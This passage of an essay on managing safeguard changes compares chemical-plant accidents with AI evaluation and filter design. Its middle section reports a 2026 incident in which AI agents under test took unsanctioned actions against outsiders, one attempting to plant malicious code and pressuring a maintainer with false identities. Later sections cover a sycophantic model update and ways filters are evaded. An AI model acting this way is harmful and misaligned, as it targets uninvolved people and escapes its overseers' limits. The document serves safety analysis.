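Those readings were a poor guide to the rest of the pipe. The CSB's final report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), explains that carbon steel with very little silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more. The section that burst contained 0.01% silicon, and the elbow just upstream contained 0.16%. Nobody measured the section again after 2002.

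Nobody had proposed the change that made the pipe dangerous, and nobody had to show that the pipe was still fit for the oil now running through it. Several people proposed a remedy, and each had to persuade managers that the pipe would fail before the next shutdown. The 1976 decision to use carbon steel stood by default, although the reasons for it no longer applied.

### How plants look for gradual change

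Plants use operating limits, periodic hazard studies and special reviews to find changes like these. An operating limit is the quickest, because it can force a review as soon as a reading crosses it. The Board's bulletin on Equilon recommended such limits after the coke drum fire. At Richmond, the sulphur limit applied to the blended feed of the whole unit, so it did not show what this pipe could withstand. The temperature limit for carbon steel did suit the pipe, but crossing it led only to a recommendation. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (2015) describes two other accidents at plants where staff had come to accept exceeding the safe operating limits. Crossing a limit needs to have a consequence that follows without further argument, such as stopping the process until someone approves a restart.

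Periodic revalidation doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. OSHA requires companies to update the full hazard study every five years so that it matches the process as it currently runs. In reply to a company's question, OSHA (2019) said that a long shutdown cannot restart the five-year period.

Richmond had completed such a study in 2009. The team, which did not include Chevron's corrosion experts, considered a leak or rupture in this line but did not list corrosion as a possible cause. The team relied on safeguards such as effective inspection without checking whether the inspection was effective. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) draws on earlier Chemical Safety Board investigations to describe similar hazard studies that missed or underrated dangers.

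Requiring a study at fixed intervals ensures that it takes place, but not that the right experts attend. After the fire, CSB urged Chevron to have qualified people review how each process might damage its equipment. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2017) records that the company had acted acceptably, and CSB says its recommendations also led to stronger rules in California.

The third remedy is a review specifically for gradual change. A team of engineers, managers and operators works through a list of prompts about equipment, processes, staff and ageing, and asks what has changed. Goff and Holroyd tried this for a day at each of three sites run by the energy company Centrica. The teams found, among other things, a study that had stalled when the person doing it moved to another post, and a need for rules on overriding automatic shutdowns. The team at one site, which had recently updated its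 hazard study, found fewer problems than the other teams, but some of the problems it found came from changes the site had made to solve earlier ones.

People who work directly with the equipment are especially useful in these reviews. *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* (2023), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a tank explosion that killed four people at a British refinery in 2011. More than ten years earlier, the refinery had begun sending a waste stream to the tank without documenting the practice, and flammable liquid collected there. Some operators knew about the liquid because they drained it off from time to time, but the permit for cleaning the tank did not mention it.

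Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards*, describe a version for the energy company E.ON. Review teams look back over five years, roughly as far as staff can remember reliably. E.ON plans to repeat the review every five years and to send high-risk sites a yearly questionnaire to check whether they need a review sooner.

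In the E.ON version, if a change has already been through management of change, the team assumes its risks are under control and moves on. That weakness would have mattered at Richmond. The prompts cover changes in feedstock, but Richmond had reviewed each new crude, so a team following E.ON's method might have skipped the sulphur.

The evidence for these reviews is thin. The Centrica trials show that the reviews can find problems other studies missed. Holroyd and colleagues report better communication and clearer priorities at E.ON, but they do not measure whether accidents or leaks became less common.

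### The AI Security Institute's incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. For some tests it builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. The model acts as an agent, working through many steps on its own with software tools. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

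AISI had deliberately loosened two safeguards for these tests. It gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters for hacking misuse, which it calls cyber classifiers, to see the models' full ability. Both choices were standard in AISI's cyber testing and common among other testers.

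In 10 of the 122 test runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. The agents used the internet connection AISI had given them and did not break out of their isolated machines.

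Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. These figures are a rough guide at best because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort.

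The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through general security monitoring, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test itself that could have blocked an action sooner.

AISI gives several reasons for what happened. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave well. Most important for management of change, AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, but it says "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities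 advanced".

Internet access and disabled filters had been tolerable with weaker models, much as carbon steel had been with less corrosive oil. The change in conditions was far easier to see at AISI than at Richmond, because a new model has a name and arrives on a known date, while the oil's sulphur content rose gradually over 28 years. But AISI routinely tests new models, so another one probably did not feel like a change, just as one more crude did not at the refinery.

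AISI has since decided that internet access "must be actively justified rather than a default". It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved within the rules. AISI presented its incident alongside others that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported, including OpenAI's incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

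The decision on internet access puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep a safeguard relaxed, which is where it needed to be at Richmond. But a justification can also go out of date, and AISI does not say when staff must write a new one.

### Tying an approval to stated capabilities

When reviewers approve loosening a safeguard, they judge that the risk will be acceptable with the safeguards that remain. That judgement holds only for models up to some level of ability, so the approval should list the model capabilities it assumes and lapse when a new model exceeds them.

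Let R(c, s) be the risk from a model with capability c under safeguards s, and suppose this risk rises with capability. If reviewers loosen the safeguards to s′, they need to find the highest capability, c*, at which R(c*, s′) is still acceptable. Their approval covers models with capability up to c*. A stronger model may push the risk past the acceptable level even if the safeguards stay at s′. In practice, c will be a short list of abilities, since a model might be poor at hacking but good at deceiving people.

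For AISI's tests, an approval might have allowed open internet access for models that complete no more than 40% (an invented figure) of a standard set of practice attacks. A model would also have counted as over the limit until someone tested it. Otherwise the approval would have covered the newest model by default, even though people know least about it.

It matters that the approval lapses rather than merely coming up for review. Chevron's staff gave what amounted to six reminders, and managers could decline each one while the refinery carried on as before. When an approval lapses, the original safeguard returns until somebody makes a new case for relaxing it. AISI could have run Mythos 5 without the internet until staff had decided, perhaps with the necessary tools already installed. The test would have been less realistic, but only during that time.

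Reviewers also need to compare each new model with the level in the original approval, not with the model before it. If they accept every model that scores 10% higher than the last, after seven models they will have accepted a score nearly double the original. Richmond's reviews of crude oils had a similar flaw, because they assessed each crude separately.

This rule would probably have made someone reconsider internet access before Mythos 5 ran, but it might not have prevented the incident. AISI had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, so reviewers could have examined the new model and renewed the approval in good faith. The wide gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a model's inclinations may matter as well as its abilities. An approval should therefore list assumptions about behaviour too, such as the belief that models with alignment training will leave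 outsiders alone without being told to.

### Are capability measurements good enough?

A critic could say that nobody can measure capabilities well enough to base limits on them. Better prompting may raise a model's score later, as OpenAI's framework notes, and a few dozen runs leave a wide margin of error. A limit of 40% may therefore look exact when the model's real ability is unknown.

Refineries allow for uncertain measurements by acting before a pipe reaches its minimum thickness. Under the default values in the CSB's final report, a pipe like Richmond's needed a wall at least 0.11 inches thick, but the alert thickness was 0.13 inches. AI developers could leave a similar margin. Suppose reviewers accept models that can complete up to 40% of the practice attacks. If better prompting has raised past scores by up to 10 points, and the small number of runs adds another 5 points of uncertainty,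 the approval should lapse at a measured score of 25%.

Richmond also shows the limits of a margin. After 2002 the pipe was losing about 0.018 inches of thickness a year, which would have used up the whole margin in 13 months, and major shutdowns were four or five years apart. A margin has to cover everything that can happen between two measurements, and no margin on the elbows could have protected a section that nobody measured. The difference between one AI model and the next may be larger than any practical margin, so testers need to measure each new model before an approval covers it.

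The objection also applies to the original approval, which depended on an estimate of what models could do. If measurements are too poor to determine when that approval should end, they were too poor to justify granting it. Poor measurements are a reason for narrower approvals. The narrowest kind lapses with every new model, which requires no measurement. That would mean more reviews, and reviewers might start approving changes without much scrutiny. It still seems the better choice where the possible harm is severe and the tests are weak.

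The objection is still partly right. The same model can become more capable when people find better prompts or connect it to better tools, but its name stays the same, so nothing triggers a new test. A team that wants to keep its internet access also has a reason not to search very hard for a model's best score, and a low score alone doesn't show whether the model is weak or the test was half-hearted.

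## The hazard review before a safeguard is loosened

A capability score indicates how much harm a model could do, but not what would happen if somebody weakened its filter. Reviewers have to work that out by thinking through the possible failures one at a time. Engineers at process plants have done this for decades and have developed methods that make the result depend less on who does the review.

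### What-if questions, checklists and guide words

The simplest method is to ask what-if questions. People who know the plant read a description of the change and ask whatever occurs to them, such as what happens if a pump stops or somebody opens the wrong valve. For each question they write down the likely result, the safeguards that would prevent or limit it, and any further action needed. This is quick, but they find only the hazards somebody thinks to ask about.

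With a checklist, reviewers answer questions that other people have drawn up from past accidents and engineering standards, and list what needs fixing. OSHA says in its guidance that checklists work well for a stable process but may miss its most recent changes, which is a weakness in a method for reviewing changes. OSHA also accepts a checklist combined with what-if questions.

A more systematic method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The British chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024). Chemical plants began to use it widely after Flixborough, according to the UK Ministry of Defence.

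A HAZOP team starts with drawings of the plant, its operating limits and its accident history. The team divides the plant into sections and states what each one should do. In the procedure the University of Idaho describes, the team then picks a quantity such as flow or pressure and combines it with a guide word such as "more" or "reverse" to describe a departure from the intended operation. It looks for possible causes and consequences, judges whether the existing protection is adequate, and suggests an action if it isn't. Then it moves on to the next guide word, the next quantity and eventually the next section. The output is a table of departures and a list of actions, each assigned to someone.

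Suppose a team had done this for the bypass at Flixborough and reached "more pressure". They would have had to ask what the pipe would do at the pressure that opened the safety valves. Nobody could have answered, because staff had never tested it that high. Even a team that knew nothing about bellows would have seen the need for that test.

The team normally includes a leader, a note-taker, designers, operators, maintenance staff and any specialists it needs. Haugen and Rausand advise in *Risk Assessment* that the leader should have no responsibility for the process under study. For the full hazard study of a plant, OSHA requires the team to include at least one employee with experience of that process and one person who knows the study method.

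Guide words can be applied to a misuse filter in much the same way. The examples below are invented.

| Guide word | Cooling water in a pipe | Requests passing through a misuse filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | The pump stops. | The filter crashes and requests go through unchecked. |
| Less | A valve sticks half shut. | To save computing power, the filter reads only the start of a long request. |
| More | Too much water overcools the vessel. | A surge in traffic makes the filter too slow, so some requests skip it. |
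| Reverse | Chemicals flow back into the water supply. | A software error swaps two labels, and the filter passes what it should block. |
| As well as | Salt gets into the water. | A harmful question arrives inside a long, harmless document. |
| Part of | The water lacks its rust inhibitor. | A user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. |
| Other than | Somebody connects steam instead of water. | A request arrives in a language that engineers never tested. |

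For a loosening, the team would ask of each row whether the weaker setting makes the failure more likely or its result worse. The method suits safeguards better than whole models because it depends on a clear statement of what each part should do, which a filter has and a general-purpose model lacks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that it is still unclear which hazardous events the developer of an advanced model should look for.

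Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend applying methods from nuclear power and aviation to the model itself. These include event trees, which follow an initial event forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees. The developer breaks each route to harm into measurable steps, and testers also search for dangers that nobody has listed. Campos and colleagues then link the risk a developer tolerates, the model's dangerous ability and the strength of its safeguards, so that any two determine the third. A developer that weakens a filter while the model stays the same has therefore accepted more risk, even if nobody has recorded it.

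### How deep to look

A full HAZOP takes a lot of expert time, so no plant could hold one for every change. The Chemical Safety Board says the depth of the analysis should ideally match the degree of risk. This is difficult because reviewers need some idea of the risk before they can decide how thoroughly to analyze it.

The size of a change is a poor guide to how thorough its hazard review should be. An engineer may be able to loosen a filter by editing a single number, whether the filter blocks swear words or questions about dangerous viruses. OSHA suggests a checklist for minor changes, but only if their effect is also well understood. Understanding the effect is the more useful condition, because people often call a change minor when they have not understood it.

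Reviewers could use a short what-if session to decide how deep the review should go. They would ask what the worst plausible harm is, whether anyone could reverse it, and which other safeguards rely on this one. If nobody can answer one of these questions, the change should get the fuller review. Loosening the swear-word filter would probably need only a checklist. Loosening the virus filter would need a HAZOP or something like it, with a biologist and someone whose job is trying to defeat filters.

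### The explosion at CONDEA Vista

In October 1998, staff at CONDEA Vista's detergent plant looked for hazards when dealing with a plugged reactor. They ran a laboratory test, calculated how much heat to expect and checked the temperature, but the reactor still exploded.

The plant had used powdered aluminium chloride to drive its reaction. The new process used powdered aluminium instead, which formed aluminium chloride inside the reactor. Aluminium powder is denser, and at first the plant fed in too much. The stirrer could not keep it all moving, so some settled and sludge blocked the outlet at the bottom. Staff tried to clear the blockage with high-pressure nitrogen and then by flushing with oil for several hours, but neither worked.

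They gave a sample of the sludge to a plant chemist and asked how to dissolve it. The chemist first put fresh aluminium powder in water and saw no reaction. But when he added water to the sludge, it gave off heat and a white gas, hydrochloric acid. He tried several water-based solutions and concluded that water was still a suitable solvent.

An engineer then estimated how much solid was in the reactor, how much energy it might release and how much heat water could absorb. Together they recommended an 8 to 1 ratio, with the water added as fast as possible so that the surplus would absorb the heat.

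The test had shown them the danger, but it was a poor model of the reactor. Gas could escape freely from the laboratory apparatus, while the reactor was much more enclosed, even with its vent pipes and relief system. The reactor also held far more material. A vessel ten times as wide and tall as another of the same shape holds a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times the surface through which to lose heat. A reaction that only warms a beaker can therefore run away in a reactor. The plan also worked only if the water kept flowing quickly, because an interruption could leave too little to absorb the heat.

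Operators added the water with the stirrer running. The temperature reading in the control room rose by 5 to 10°C and then settled, and the chemist and the engineer went home for the night. The sensor was in still liquid in a pipe between the reactor and another vessel, so it did not reliably show the temperature in the reactor.

The shift supervisor then telephoned the process supervisor, who had not been at the plant that day, and suggested the short burst of steam. His one-line note and a brief conversation at the change of shift did not make clear that the burst should be short. An operator turned on the steam, and within minutes it reacted with the aluminium and aluminium chloride in the sludge and the reactor blew up. Nobody was close to it, but three people were burned, another hurt his back in a fall, and the damage came to about $13 million.

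The Chemical Safety Board thought a hazard analysis of the proposed procedure could have helped identify these problems. A HAZOP team considering "less flow" would have had to discuss what would happen if the water stopped. Considering "other than water" might have led the team to steam, which brings heat as well as water. Water can react with aluminium at higher temperatures to form hydrogen, so the chemist's reassuring test with fresh powder did not show that steam was safe. The team would also have asked how operators would know that the reactor was overheating, and someone might then have checked where the sensor was.

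But even an excellent review of the water plan would not have covered the steam, because the supervisors added it afterwards.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar failure despite having much better tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

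The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. During one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update therefore loosened a safeguard, although nobody had proposed doing so.

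Most of the evidence before release was favourable. Results generally looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. A small group of users tried the new version in a live comparison and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but it had no release test for sycophancy.

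The warning came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, even though the measurements looked good. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

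The user trial had the same weakness as the sensor at CONDEA Vista. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so a sycophantic model could do better in the trial because of the fault that reviewers needed to find. The new training score came from the same kind of feedback, so the trial was not an independent check on it. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were based on something other than user approval.

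OpenAI said it would change its approval process so that problems with a model's honesty, reliability or personality could block a release, even when the evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. These are sensible remedies, but tests for sycophancy won't catch other problems. The commitment to act on testers' unease is more useful against the next problem, because there may be no test for it yet.

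The problem was clear by the Sunday after the release. That night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Some changes can reasonably get a lighter review because a fast reversal limits the damage from a missed hazard. But a reversal would not help if a loosened filter had already given someone usable instructions for a weapon.

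### Two loosenings of the same protection

Each part of the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how two reviews can both be correct and still miss most of the risk.

A misuse filter checks 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its present setting, A, catches 98% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the benign ones. A proposed setting, B, catches 94% and wrongly blocks 0.1%. Switching to B would cut wrongful blocks from about 50,000 a day to 10,000, but the filter would miss six harmful requests a day instead of two.

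A second, independent monitor checks what the filter lets through and catches 90% of the harmful requests the filter missed. The number that get past both is the total number of harmful requests multiplied by the share each layer misses. At setting A, this is 100 × 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 a day. One team might propose setting B to help users, while another proposes removing the monitor to save computing power.

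| Filter setting | Monitor | Harmful requests past both layers, per day | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | On | 0.2 | – |
| B | On | 0.6 | 3 times |
| A | Off | 2 | 10 times |
| B | Off | 6 | 30 times |

The team reviewing the filter finds a threefold rise, and the team reviewing the monitor finds a tenfold one. Each correctly notes that the other safeguard is still in place. Together, the two changes raise the starting figure of 0.2 a day to 6, because each team was relying on the layer that the other was weakening. Adding the two increases to the starting figure would give only 2.4. If the developer had decided to tolerate no more than three a day, each change would pass its own review, but the two together would exceed the limit.

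The calculation also depends on the layers being independent, meaning that the monitor catches harmful requests the filter misses at the same rate as any others. Two layers trained on similar examples may well miss the same requests. If the monitor catches only half of what the filter misses, one harmful request a day gets through at setting A, and three at setting B.

Removing the monitor then looks less serious, because it was catching fewer harmful requests than everyone thought. At setting A, the number getting through only doubles, from one to two. Reviewers who compared only the ratios might be reassured, even though the risk before any change was five times their estimate. They need to state the number of harmful requests getting through as well as the ratio, and to test the monitor on requests that have already got past the filter.

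Layers can also fail at the same time. Suppose both run on one computing service, which is down for 1% of the day, or about 14 minutes, while requests continue to go through. On average, one harmful request a day would pass during the outage, raising the daily total at setting A from 0.2 to about 1.2, even if the two layers shared no blind spots.

Loosening one layer can also put more strain on the other. At setting B the monitor has to check 40,000 more benign requests a day. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, staff get 400 extra alerts a day and may overlook a real one among them. The number of harmful requests may also rise above 100, since people who find a filter easier to get past have a reason to come back.

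### Bhopal

The worst chemical accident in history happened at a plant where several safeguards were out of service at the same time. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made pesticides at Bhopal and stored methyl isocyanate there, a very poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, about a tonne of water got into a tank holding about 40 tons of the chemical. The reaction heated the tank until a safety valve opened, and the gas spread over the city while people slept. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) gives an estimate of 3,800 immediate deaths. *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2024) cites Indian government figures of 15,248 people killed as a direct result.

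Union Carbide blamed sabotage, and an investigation sponsored by the Indian government blamed corporate negligence. They disagreed about how the water got in, but they agreed that the safeguards listed in Loss Prevention Bulletin had failed. Nobody had fitted the metal plates that would have kept water out of the tanks while workers washed the pipes. The refrigeration system meant to keep the liquid cold contained no refrigerant. The tank alarms did not work. A scrubber for neutralising escaping gas was idle, and a flare tower for burning it could not operate. The last defence, a curtain of water sprays, was ineffective.

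These safeguards went out of use at different times. Broughton says that the flare had been out of action for three months and the scrubber for three weeks. According to *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, which is on a campaign website, Union Carbide's own report dates the scrubber's move to standby earlier, to 23 October. That was the day after the plant stopped making methyl isocyanate. The tank was still full, though putting the scrubber on standby might have seemed reasonable once production had stopped. A reviewer who considered only the scrubber might also have relied on the flare as a backup without knowing that it was out of use.

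Turning off the refrigeration also undermined the tank's high-temperature alarm. The design called for storage at 0°C, with the alarm set at 11°C. Without refrigeration the tank stood at 15 to 20°C, and nobody had changed the alarm setting, according to Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *It Happened 40 Years Ago*. Even a working alarm would have been useless at that setting, because the temperature was normally above it. A reviewer needed to ask which other safeguards depended on the tank being cold.

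The water may have resulted from earlier changes that had each seemed reasonable. Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy — Part III*, trace these changes back to the plant's construction. Its builders saved money by using carbon steel instead of stainless steel for the tanks' vent pipes. Carbon steel rusts in moist air, and rust turns methyl isocyanate vapour into a solid that clogs pipes. But a constant flow of nitrogen kept air out, so the cheaper steel was acceptable.

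Soon after production began, staff stopped using the pumps that moved the liquid to the pesticide unit, presumably because they were unreliable. They pushed it out with nitrogen pressure instead, which meant closing the vent valve and interrupting the flow of nitrogen through the vent pipes. The pipes rusted and clogged, so workers began to wash them routinely with water, which the original design had kept away from the tanks. Bloch and Vaughen think an attempt to clean the vent valve probably let water into the tank, though Union Carbide's account of sabotage contradicts this.

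Working safeguards might not have prevented the disaster. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), the water curtain was not designed for such a large release, and the reaction might have overwhelmed the scrubber too. But Union Carbide's report, as quoted on the campaign site, said a colder tank would have slowed the reaction and left much more time to respond. The National Research Council lists poor management of change among the root causes that earlier reports had identified.

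Reviewers can avoid this mistake only if they know the state of the other safeguards, so a plant or an AI developer needs a current list of every safeguard that is off, weakened or waiting for repair. Each new review should start from that list. The AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026 combined open internet access, disabled filters and no real-time monitoring that could block an agent's actions. Each of these conditions had a plausible explanation, but with a list, reviewers would at least have seen all three together. For two or three safeguards, reviewers can work out every combination, as in the table for the filter. Ten safeguards have 1,024 combinations of on and off, so reviewers would have to concentrate on the safeguards that protect against the same harm.

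### Stating what a loosening gains

A review that lists only the dangers of loosening a safeguard will make nearly every loosening look wrong. In the invented example, setting A wrongly blocks about 50,000 requests a day, and only about one in 500 of all the requests it blocks is harmful. Some of the wrongly blocked requests would come from nurses asking about overdoses or engineers trying to repair a security flaw, and delaying these people could also do harm. Some users will learn to disguise legitimate questions, and others will move to a model with weaker safeguards.

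With the monitor still on, setting B each day avoids 40,000 wrongful blocks and lets through 0.4 more harmful requests, which is 100,000 wrongful blocks avoided for each additional harmful request. If each wrongful block wastes one minute, that saves people nearly 1,700 hours per additional harmful request. Most people would accept that trade if the request were for help with a crude scam email, but not if it could help somebody start an epidemic. Reviewers therefore cannot use the ratio to decide until they have judged how bad the harm would be.

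Stating the benefit may also lead reviewers to a better proposal. The developer could keep setting A for biology and use B for everything else, which would help most users without making the worst harms more likely. If the developer wants to remove the monitor to save computing power, the team can ask whether one that uses less would be enough. Reviewers can easily miss these options when one side talks only about annoyed users and the other only about catastrophe.

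British safety regulation has a rule for weighing the two. Feakins and colleagues describe the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A safeguard should therefore stay even when it costs somewhat more than it seems to be worth. People who want to loosen one would have to show that keeping it imposes a grossly disproportionate cost. Setting B might meet that test for scam emails. A modest saving on computing would be a weak reason to remove the monitor.

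### How reviews become paperwork

A hazard review can turn into a form that people fill in after they have made the decision. Writing about safety cases, Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm that a system is safe. Hazard reviews can fail in the same way. If a launch date is already public, reviewers may look for reasons why the change is acceptable and stop when they have enough. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggest instead treating a system as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe. They also acknowledge critics who say that safety cases give false assurance, and note that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work.

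Repetition is another cause. Where HAZOP is well established at a plant, each further study finds substantially fewer medium and high risks, according to the IChemE Safety Centre. This is partly because earlier studies already found the problems. But a team that expects to find nothing may copy its old answers. The Centre warns against copying a study even between supposedly identical units, because people operate them differently. An AI developer that releases a model every few weeks would also be tempted to copy old answers. For mature plants, the Centre recommends concentrating on what has changed since the last good study, including changes too gradual for anyone to have proposed them.

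Vague answers can also make a review look complete. "The monitor will catch it" fills the box for existing protection but leaves out what share the monitor catches, on which requests, and whether it is on this week. Reviewers should ask for the test result and its date. They should also write down their assumptions, as OSHA advises, so that the next team can see when one is no longer true.

Even a good review achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. OSHA's rules for full hazard studies require employers to resolve the team's recommendations promptly, keep a written schedule for the work and document the outcome. At Bhopal, a Union Carbide safety audit in May 1982 found that toxic releases were possible from the methyl isocyanate production unit and its storage areas. Loss Prevention Bulletin recounts that a year later, the Indian subsidiary's action plan described the problems as "either corrected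 or in the process of being corrected". More leaks followed in 1983 and 1984. Before anyone marks a finding as closed, somebody should inspect the valve or rerun the test on the filter.

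## Who approves a change

After reviewers list the hazards, someone has to decide whether to make the change. OSHA's rule lets the employer choose who decides, so a plant could comply by letting a shift supervisor approve every change, including those the supervisor proposed. In its bulletin on the Equilon fire, the Chemical Safety Board advises that changes be approved at a level of management that matches the risk.

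### Levels of approval

Plants that follow this advice usually rank each change by how likely an accident is and how bad it could be. In a typical scheme, a supervisor might approve a different make of gauge, an operations manager might approve a faster pump, and only the plant manager could approve a change that might release toxic gas beyond the site. Specialists sign too. A corrosion engineer's signature confirms that the steel suits the liquid, while the manager's signature accepts whatever risk remains. If the form doesn't separate these, each may assume that the other has weighed the risk.

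The ranking matters as much as the signature because it determines who sees the form. Someone in a hurry has a reason to rank a change low, so someone outside the project should check the ranking.

Approval fails most predictably when the approver also has to meet a production target. A manager who refuses a change while the plant is idle sees the lost production that same week, but nobody will ever know if the refusal prevented an accident. Even an honest manager in that position will tend to find the reassuring evidence more convincing. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, supervisors knew that a level transmitter was faulty but signed off on equipment checks that nobody had done. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) took this as a sign of production pressure.

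Requiring more signatures is a common remedy, but it can let more dangerous changes through. Suppose one careful reader catches half of all dangerous proposals. If five people sign in turn, and each skims the form expecting the others to read it closely, each might catch only 10%. Together they would catch 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, which is fewer than the careful reader catches alone. Even that figure assumes that each person's chance of catching a problem is independent of the others'. In practice, the last person to sign sees four signatures already on the page, which makes it harder to object.

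Approval can also come after the work is done. By then the pipe is welded or the new filter is running, so refusing the change means undoing something that seems to be fine, rather than choosing a different plan.

### Texas City

The explosion at Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators overfilled a tower while restarting a process unit, and flammable liquid shot out of a stack and exploded. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, everyone who died was in or near nine contractor trailers, one of which was 121 feet (37 metres) from the unit.

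BP had put the trailers there to give contractors easy access to their work. The unit contained large quantities of flammable liquid and had a long history of leaks and fires. The refinery had begun a management-of-change review for the largest trailer, but contractors moved in before anyone had resolved the review's open questions or given final approval. The trailer changed how many people would be there if something went wrong. It did not affect the process itself, so it is easy to see why people treated the paperwork as a formality.

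After the accident, the American Petroleum Institute issued a standard that bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas and requires a safety analysis for every occupied portable building. At a refinery that follows the standard, no manager can approve a wooden trailer in a hazardous area, so managers don't have to weigh its convenience against the blast risk. Some relaxations of AI safeguards should probably also be banned outright, with no one allowed to approve them.

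BP had also cut budgets and staff and reorganised the refinery without management-of-change reviews. The cuts affected maintenance shutdowns, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. Some people in key jobs worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. The CSB concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had assessed how such changes affected safety.

That is plausible, but it depends on who would have read the assessment. The same investigation found that BP's chief executive and board did not oversee safety effectively. A refinery manager could hardly have refused a budget cut ordered from above. The assessment would have helped only if it had reached someone who could restore the money, or at least close a unit the refinery could no longer staff properly.

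The Board asked OSHA to require management-of-change reviews for organisational changes that may affect process safety, including mergers, reorganisations, changes in staffing levels or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. Of the 26 recommendations the Board made after Texas City, this was the only one still open by March 2025, with OSHA's response marked "unacceptable". In a 2009 memorandum, OSHA told its regional offices that a reorganisation or budget cut can trigger the existing rule if it changes something the rule already covers, such as an operating or maintenance procedure. But a company can lose half its experienced operators without changing any procedure, so the rule may not apply.

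California went further after the Richmond fire. Its refinery rule, in force since October 2017, has a separate section on organisational change. If a change will last more than 90 days, a team must assess its effect before the refinery cuts staff, lowers the grade of a job, changes the length of shifts or gives people more responsibilities. The assessment must consider human factors such as workload and fatigue. The rule also covers contractors in permanent positions, so a refinery cannot avoid a review by replacing its own staff with them.

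AI developers reorganise often. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Whether or not they are right, a comparable move at a refinery would need a review beforehand under the wording proposed to OSHA. The reviewers would list the checks the team performs, ask who will perform each one after the move, and find out whether the team can still delay a release when its new managers want good publicity.

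### The nuclear rule

In all these cases the company approves its own changes. US nuclear power plants follow a different rule, 10 CFR 50.59, which lets the company approve some changes itself but requires prior consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for others. The distinction relies on the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents its designers considered.

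The company first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If it would, the company must apply for a licence amendment. Otherwise, staff screen the change by asking whether it could harm any function, procedure or method of analysis described in the safety report. If the answer is no, they record why and go ahead. Under the industry's guidance, which the NRC has endorsed, they should answer yes to any adverse effect, however small, because they assess its size in the next step.

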